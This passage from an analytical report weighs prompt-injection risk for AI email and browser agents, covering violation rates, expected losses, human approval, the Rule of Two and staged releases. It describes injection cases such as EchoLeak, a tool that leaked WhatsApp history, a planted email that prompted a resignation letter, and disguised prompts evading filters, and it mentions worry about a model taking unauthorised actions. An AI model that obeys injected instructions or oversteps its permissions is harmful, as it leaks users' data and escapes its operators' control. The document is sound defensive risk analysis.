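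Uncertainty about exposure also raises the expected loss. If the company considers the three exposures equally likely, their average is about 1,350 hostile messages a year, and the expected loss at a 0.2% failure rate is $135,000, nearly four times the middle estimate. The chance of at least one violation rises only from 52% to 53%.

A rough measurement of exposure takes little effort. Three days of mail is 30,000 messages, which would include about 30 hostile ones at the highest exposure rate, 3 at the middle rate and probably none at the lowest. That is too many messages to read by hand, so the company would run a detector and have a person check what it flags. Many of the flags are likely to be false alarms. When Google scanned web pages, most of the injections it found were in research papers, blog posts and other material about prompt injection. A company's inbox may well contain security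 newsletters, which could trigger false alarms in the same way.

### Crude attacks and targeted campaigns

Multiplying exposure by a benchmark rate gives the right answer only if the hostile mail is about as effective as the benchmark's attacks. Most of it is probably weaker. Anthropic and its partners selected the 1,130 attacks in Anthropic's test because they worked across many models. Zhang and colleagues found no computer-optimised attacks in CVs, only text that a person could have written.

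Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 of the injections they had found, asking each model to summarise the page. Closed commercial models followed the injected instruction in 0.6% of trials (5 of 800), and small open-weight models did so in 4.2%. The results show that even crude text sometimes works, but they aren't violation rates for agents, because the models had no tools to misuse and many of the instructions asked for something harmless, such as a list of random numbers.

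A targeted campaign can be much stronger than the benchmark. The stronger version of Shade hijacked Opus 5 in over 90% of its coding attempts, though it had advantages that few real attackers share. The company can allow for both kinds of attacker by calculating them separately:

expected violations = N₁·v₁ + N₂·v₂

Here N₁ is the number of crude messages and N₂ is the number of targeted campaigns. A campaign may include dozens of emails, so v₂ should be the k-attempt success rate for the company's own scenario. Suppose 364 crude messages a year each have a 0.02% chance of success, and one campaign a year has a 50% chance. The expected number of violations is 0.07 + 0.5, or 0.57 a year.

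This total is close to the original 0.73, but nearly nine-tenths of it now comes from a single attacker, so blocking every crude message would hardly change it. A law firm working on a secret takeover should therefore focus on estimating how likely it is to be targeted and on testing its own assistant against an attacker who adapts. The benchmark rate probably overstates the risk for a company that nobody would bother to target.

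### Rare large losses

The $50,000 average can include losses of very different sizes. Suppose that 99 of every 100 violations cost $10,000 each, to investigate the leak and notify a client, and the other costs $4 million because the leaked file contained trade secrets. The average is still about $50,000, but four-fifths of it comes from the $4 million loss.

The company is unlikely to learn the true average loss from its own records. At 0.73 violations a year, the first ten would take about 14 years, and there is a 90% chance that none of them would be the expensive kind. In that case, the company would estimate the average loss at $10,000, a fifth of its true value.

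If a $4 million loss would bankrupt the company, it makes more sense to limit the chance of that loss. Comparing the expected loss with the value of the agent's work is the wrong test, because a company that has closed can't use profits from good years to offset the loss. At a violation rate of 0.2%, the chance of a $4 million loss is about 0.7% a year. The company would meet a 1% limit on ruinous losses, even though it has a 52% chance of some violation. The company therefore needs to specify which outcome a limit like "1% a year" applies to.

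The two kinds of violation may also have different rates. An attacker may find it easier to get the assistant to forward an ordinary file than one marked secret, or may try much harder for the secret one. If each forbidden outcome has its own rate vᵢ and loss Lᵢ, the expected loss becomes N·Σ vᵢ·Lᵢ. Few published tests have enough attempts to estimate the rate for each outcome, so the company would have to test its most expensive outcomes itself.

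### One attack on every copy

The formulas assume that each hostile message succeeds or fails independently, but one message that works can defeat every copy of an agent. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking anything. According to Shekhar's *Prompt Injection via Email*, Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, on its own servers and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Until then, the same email could have worked against any company using the affected product.

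Buying from a different vendor may not help much. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. The sample is small, but it suggests that attacks that defeat a strong model tend to defeat many others too.

Within one company, correlation between failures changes the chance of having any violations in a year, but not the expected number. Suppose successful messages arrive in batches of ten, because the attacker sends the same text to ten employees whose assistants all obey it. The company still expects 0.73 violations a year, but they now come from an expected 0.073 incidents, so the chance of having any is about 7% instead of 52%. When an incident happens, the company loses ten files.

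For a vendor or an insurer, the difference is much larger. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same assistant, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a $50,000 loss. If the losses are independent, about 10 companies suffer one each year, and the total exceeds $1 million only about once in 600 years. If one attack hits every copy or none, all 1,000 companies lose money in one year out of 100, for a total of $50 million, and no company loses anything in the other 99. The average is $500,000 a year in both cases. An insurer with $1 million in reserve would very rarely run short in the first case, but in the second it could go decades without a claim and then fall $49 million short.

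Real losses will fall between these extremes because companies give their agents different tools and data. An insurer can't use the per-attempt rate or a long period without claims to determine where. It would learn more by testing one attack on many customers' configurations and counting how many it defeats.

### Comparing the agent with an employee

The company also needs to decide what to compare the agent with. A target of zero violations makes sense for harm that would be impossible without the agent. For example, a mail rule that forwards every invoice to the accounts department never follows instructions in an email, so if such a rule can do the job, the agent introduces all the risk of prompt injection. But a mail rule can't summarise an inbox or answer a client. If the alternative is a person, who can also be deceived, the company should compare the value of each option minus its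 expected loss.

Simulated phishing gives some idea of how often people fail. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho and colleagues sent ten fake phishing campaigns to about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked the link in the least convincing message, which asked them to update a password, while about 31% clicked the link in a message about the organisation's holiday policy. By the end, more than half of the employees had clicked at least once. All of these rates are well above the 0.2% for Opus 5.

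Comparing employees' click rate with the agent's violation rate makes the agent look much better than it is, because the violation rate measures completed actions and a click is usually only the first step. The employee may still notice something wrong before typing a password or sending a file. If employees clicked on 2% of 365 hostile messages, and one click in ten led to a leak, the company would expect 0.73 leaks a year, the same as from the agent at 0.2%. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, and whether the employees or the agent would cause fewer leaks depends on it.

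People and agents also fall for different messages. A person reading the screen won't see white text on a white background, and a message about holiday entitlement doesn't give an agent a personal reason to worry. An employee who becomes suspicious can warn colleagues, but when one copy of an agent resists an attack, the next copy may be just as exposed. Employees also differ from one another, so a message that deceives one will often fail on the next.

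In many offices, employees remain targets even when they use an agent. A manager who asks the agent for a summary of the morning's email can still open the inbox and click on a phishing link. The company then has to add the agent's expected loss to the employee's and subtract the losses the agent prevents by catching phishing messages before the employee sees them.

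## Deploying, restricting or withholding an agent

A company that finds its email assistant too risky can restrict it before giving up on it. If the assistant reads mail only from known senders, fewer hostile inputs reach it, which lowers the exposure N. If a person approves outgoing messages, fewer attacks end in a violation, which lowers the violation rate v. If the assistant can't open the most sensitive files, a violation does less harm, which lowers the average loss L. Each restriction also makes the assistant less useful. Most decisions about agents are choices among such restrictions, and people disagree about how much weight to give a measured failure rate when making them.

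### Ruling out any repeatable violation

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the attack success rate against its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to see how releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection.

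An attacker who finds a text that works can send it to every customer, so the average success rate across the texts testers tried hardly matters, even if it is lower than 11.2%. If one success could empty a bank account or reveal a planned takeover, the company has to assume that somebody will eventually find such a text, since no test can show that none exists.

A rule that keeps an agent out of high-stakes work if attackers can break it at all would exclude every model in both of the large public competitions, however much their rates differed. It might exclude people as well, because a persistent phisher can usually deceive somebody. An attacker also has to find text that works, get it in front of the agent and use it before the vendor fixes the weakness.

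Much therefore depends on what counts as high stakes. The argument is hard to rebut when the company couldn't survive the loss, and David C similarly advises that a language model may not be suitable if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk. But the rule is much too strict for an assistant that sorts newsletters.

### Managing the rate like any other risk

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) argues for accepting some failures. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering, which people also reduce without eliminating. On this view, a company that waits for a complete fix will probably wait forever and lose the benefits of the agent.

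OpenAI tries to find attacks before criminals do. It trained a model to write prompt injections, test them in a simulator, read a record of the target agent's reasoning and actions, and revise them. One of the resulting attacks planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It hopes repeating this cycle will make attacks steadily more expensive.

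Banks manage card fraud in a broadly similar way, but they have advantages that an agent's operator lacks. A bank sees real fraud every month across millions of transactions and can reverse many of the payments. An agent's operator has a rate measured on attacks that a tester chose, and that rate can change quickly, as it did for Claude Opus 5 when Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker. Nobody can recall a leaked client file. The loss may also fall on someone who never accepted the risk, such as the client.

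Treating an agent's failure rate as an ordinary risk works best when losses are small, reversible and quickly noticed. A company can partly ensure this by choosing what the agent is allowed to do.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Some security specialists prefer to assume that attackers will succeed and ask what happens next. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), uses "maximum completed effect" as its key quantity, meaning the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

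Estimating that effect doesn't require an attack success rate. If the email assistant can't send anything outside the company, even a model that obeys every injected instruction can't email a client file to a stranger. That remains true when attackers improve. An engineer can check the restriction by inspecting the assistant's tools and network access. In the earlier example, showing by tests alone that the assistant meets a 1% yearly limit took about 109,000 failed attacks.

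David C recommends this approach and wants developers to rely mainly on safeguards that don't use a language model. He suggests imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

Following the rule strictly would make the email assistant nearly useless. A stranger has no right to search client files, so the assistant couldn't search them either after opening a stranger's email. Some attacks also use only actions that the agent must be able to take. In the competition scenario where the assistant left a contract deadline out of its summary, the attacker needed only an assistant that could mark mail as read and write summaries.

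Companies and vendors also get permissions wrong. In *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in July that researchers had found a weakness in Google's agent platform that let them create a rogue agent with a single edit permission. One compromised agent could then take over every other agent in the same project. A customer relying on separate agents to contain the damage would have had much less protection than expected.

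A company should start by limiting the agent's permissions, because this can rule out whole kinds of loss regardless of how good the attackers are. The failure rate then helps the company judge the harm that is still possible. If that harm includes a loss the company couldn't survive, it should remove more permissions or not give the agent the job.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

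- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state, such as by editing a record, or communicate externally

A new session starts with an empty context window, so the model no longer sees text from the previous session. If a job needs all three properties in one session, the agent shouldn't work autonomously and must be supervised by a person or validated by another reliable check.

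Meta's own example is an email agent very like the one in this example, which has all three properties by default. Removing any one of them blocks the theft of private mail, but in a different way each time:

| Property removed | Change to the email assistant | Main effect on risk | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Lowers N | Summaries of mail from strangers |
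| B | It runs in a test environment without sensitive data | Lowers L | Nearly all real office work |
| C | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | Lowers v for leaks | Unsupervised replies to new contacts |

In a real office, a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's message, and criminals may take over a trusted account, so removing A reduces exposure but does not eliminate it. A trusted recipient can also receive the wrong client's file.

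Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another within a session. For example, an agent might first browse the web without access to private data, then gain access to internal systems after losing the ability to communicate externally. It can't safely regain that ability in the same session, because an instruction from the web may still be in its context.

The rule targets the worst consequences of injection. Meta says that it covers neither lesser consequences, such as false information in the agent's answer, nor the agent's own mistakes. An operator who follows the rule still needs to test for both.

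OpenAI offers customers a similar trade. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, February 2026) announced an optional setting for people such as executives and security teams. The setting turns off Agent Mode and limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request can carry data out of OpenAI's network. OpenAI extended the setting to personal accounts in June, though it had said most users don't need it. For ordinary users of Atlas, OpenAI recommends a milder restriction: keeping the agent logged out of websites unless the task requires an account. This lowers L because a hijacked agent can then steal less.

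### Separating untrusted text from decisions

An agent can sometimes keep all three properties if no single model combines them. David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on preventing injection through design.

In one common design, a planning model sees only the user's request. If the user asks it to add Anna's meeting to the calendar, it writes a short program that finds Anna's latest email, gets the date from it, and creates a calendar entry. Ordinary software runs the program, and a separate reading model opens the email and returns the date. If the email tells the agent to forward client files, the reading model may be fooled, but it has no tools, so it can't forward them, and the software rejects any output that isn't a date.

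The attacker can still supply a false date. The danger is greater if the program sends a report to "the address in Anna's email", because whoever wrote the email chooses where the report goes. The software therefore has to track where each value came from and refuse, for instance, to send a confidential file to an address taken from an untrusted message.

If the software works correctly, this design can reduce v to zero for the outcomes that the software blocks. It doesn't prevent false dates or misleading summaries. It also can't handle requests such as "do whatever Anna asks", where the untrusted text has to determine the plan. Testers can concentrate their attacks on the values that untrusted text is still allowed to influence.

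### Human approval and its limits

Requiring human approval lowers the violation rate, v, only to the extent that reviewers reject malicious actions. If a tired reviewer approves 80% of them, v falls by only a fifth.

Malicious requests are hard for reviewers to catch because they are so rare. The email assistant in the earlier example would leak a file 0.73 times a year at a violation rate of 0.2%. If it asks for approval of 200 messages a day for 250 working days, about one request in 68,000 will be malicious. If it asks only about messages to recipients it has never written to, and sends five of those a day, the share rises to about one in 1,700, assuming that thieves always use a new address. The reviewer is also more likely to read five requests a day carefully than 200.

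Meta notes that a design that follows the Rule of Two can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. An operator can measure blind approval by occasionally inserting a harmless but clearly forbidden request and counting how many reviewers approve it.

OpenAI advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect of an action, the data or system it would change, and the destination, because the name of a familiar tool isn't enough. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs, in which a malicious add-on disguised as a source of random facts changed its own description so that the agent sent a user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's number. The user had already approved the genuine WhatsApp tool, so an approval prompt that only named the tool would have looked normal.

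Some violations pass every check a reviewer would normally make. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a software subscription that is about to lapse. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the spending limit, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody authorised. A rule that sends every new commitment to a person for review would catch this.

Approval can also come too late. An agent whose outgoing message is blocked may already have read a sensitive file, and may be able to disclose the contents by another permitted route. A company that relies on approval should therefore also limit what the agent can read.

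### Anthropic's staged release

Anthropic released its browser agent in stages and published test results at each one. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. The drop from 23.6% to 11.2% that Willison criticised came from Anthropic's tests of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Those tests used an experimental autonomous mode, whereas by default the agent asked for confirmation before high-risk actions such as buying something or sharing personal data.

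Anthropic also reduced exposure and losses during the pilot by blocking financial websites, adult content and pirated content, and by asking for trusted testers whose set-ups weren't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It wanted to bring its rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release but didn't name a figure.

On a separate set of four kinds of browser attack, the new safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to 0%. The set may have been small, since 5 out of 14 rounds to 35.7%. If it had only 14 cases, the upper bound on the final rate would be about 19%.

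| Stage | Access | Published result with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Improved version of the extension | 1.4% with Opus 4.5 |
| 2026 | Every paid plan | 0% with Opus 5, 0.3% with Fable 5 |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. For the November version, Anthropic used an internal attacker that tried and combined techniques known to be effective. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that none of the attacks in an earlier test succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic therefore replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

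On the new test, Opus 4.5 had a failure rate of 17.6% without safeguards, counting only the attacks that the model saw. The strongest safeguards from November 2025 reduced that only to 16.7%, about 12 times the 1.4% measured for the product when Anthropic launched it. The factor is rough because Anthropic had also changed the reasoning setting and the grading. Even so, a release threshold means little unless it is tied to a specific test, and the developer should be ready to apply the same threshold to a harder one.

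A threshold should also account for how many people will use the agent. If a developer goes from 1,000 users to a million and each user faces the same number of attacks, the violation rate has to fall from 11.2% to 0.0112% to keep total violations constant. An individual user's risk depends only on the rate, but a developer worried about bad publicity or compensation claims has reason to track the total.

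Anthropic gave the agent more freedom as the rates fell. In the 2026 version, a classifier checks each proposed action against the user's request, and users no longer have to approve every step, though they can restore manual approval. The safeguards are clearly better than those of the pilot, but customers as a group may not be losing less, since many more people can use the agent and it acts with less supervision.

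### Asking for more evidence as autonomy grows

OpenAI tells companies to set a clear checkpoint before they expand what an agent can do. At this checkpoint, the security team should write down how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval. Before granting broad autonomy, the team should also rehearse its response to incidents, including an attempted transfer of sensitive data. As an example of intermediate autonomy, OpenAI describes a coding agent that may read code, run approved tests and propose a change but may not merge it.

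OpenAI's gate has no numerical threshold, but a company can set one. Suppose the email assistant initially writes only to colleagues, where a typical violation costs $5,000, and the company wants to let it write to clients, where a typical violation costs $50,000. To keep the expected loss the same, the company has to lower the highest acceptable violation rate by a factor of ten. To demonstrate the lower rate, about ten times as many attacks must fail. If the company can't run that many tests, it can let the assistant draft messages to clients and have a person send them.

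### Whether an injection rate has decided a release

Developers do withhold models, but the decisions they have explained in public were based on other risks. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing several delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had also limited internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

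Reports differ on what the six weeks in the headlines refer to. Johnson applies them to the release, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, confirms the pause on general release. Nolan adds that Amodei described the decision as proactive and not a response to an incident.

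Misuse classifiers are meant to stop users from getting help with things like hacking, so they don't directly protect a user whose agent reads an email from a stranger. The limit on internal use is more relevant to agents, because Anthropic was worried about a model taking unauthorised actions, but that worry concerns the model's own behaviour. An earlier case has a similar limitation. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety.

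Developers' safety frameworks mostly address larger dangers than a leaked client file. Anthropic (2026), for example, describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. xAI (2026) does include vulnerability to jailbreaks among the behaviours it evaluates. An earlier xAI framework also set a numerical condition for deployment, that a model be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark, but a threshold this loose may hardly constrain developers.

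The published criteria for particular products are matters of judgement. Anthropic wrote that its defences gave it the confidence to make the browser agent generally available. OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, including network access for its coding agent, and will remove the label once it decides that security advances have reduced the risk enough. Neither company stated what injection rate would have changed its decision. Customers could more easily hold developers to their word if developers published such a rate before testing.

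### Whether tests predict incidents

To check test results against attacks in actual use, a researcher would need the product's attack success rate measured before an incident, the number of hostile inputs it received in use and the number that succeeded. The best-known field cases lack at least one of these figures. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is typical. Researchers proved that it could be exploited, and Microsoft found no sign that it had been. Those findings are compatible with either a high or a low attack success rate before the incident.

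Soon after Atlas launched in October 2025, several security researchers showed publicly that they could manipulate the agent with a few words hidden in a shared document or a link (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) described an attack that made xAI's Grok leak users' chats and other personal information. The attacker disguised the instructions so that text filters didn't recognise them. Days earlier, another hidden instruction had made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password.

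These cases support the competitions' general finding that skilled people can break deployed agents. They are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed, because researchers publish the attack that worked and seldom the many that failed. Bug bounties test the product as customers use it, but a count of paid reports also can't be turned into a rate without the number of attempts.

The absence of large losses so far is also weak evidence that agents are safe. David C points out that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites but few sites had dealt with the weakness. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

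An attack success rate doesn't measure how long a vendor takes to fix a flaw. The researchers had reported the Grok flaw in June, and Grok was still leaking data when the story appeared in August. Once an attack works reliably, customers' losses depend heavily on how long it keeps working. A buyer should therefore ask how quickly a vendor has fixed previously reported flaws, as well as how its agent performed in tests.

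### When to test again

Smaller changes can be as good a reason to retest an agent as a new model. The zero rate that The Decoder reported for Opus 5 in the browser held only with auto mode on. With it off, the rate was 3.7%. An administrator who changes one setting may therefore no longer be able to rely on the agent's test results.

New tools and permissions need testing in combination. Reading client files and sending external mail may each be acceptable alone, but together they give an agent a way to leak the files. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may gain write access after an update, and recommends keeping the new function switched off until its owner has reviewed it. Given the Invariant Labs demonstration, the same precaution is sensible when a tool's description changes.

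New attacks or a rise in exposure should trigger a retest, even if the agent hasn't changed. SmarterArticles cites figures from the security firm Check Point showing that detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Detections include false alarms, and Check Point's customers may not be typical. But an operator who had assumed one hostile message in 10,000 would have good reason to measure again.

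The type of retest should depend on what changed. After a minor edit, replaying recorded attacks takes little effort and can show whether someone has accidentally disabled a safeguard. If the agent gets a new model or a new way to send data out, testers should use an attacker who can adapt. They should also keep some attacks from developers, since Anthropic, for example, trains its later models and safeguards on attacks that beat its current models.

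An operator can act before anyone publishes an attack. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine their methods, and recommends logging the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. If the email assistant suddenly makes several failed attempts to forward files, the company should suspend its access to outgoing mail, find the message responsible and test the assistant against variations of it before restoring access.
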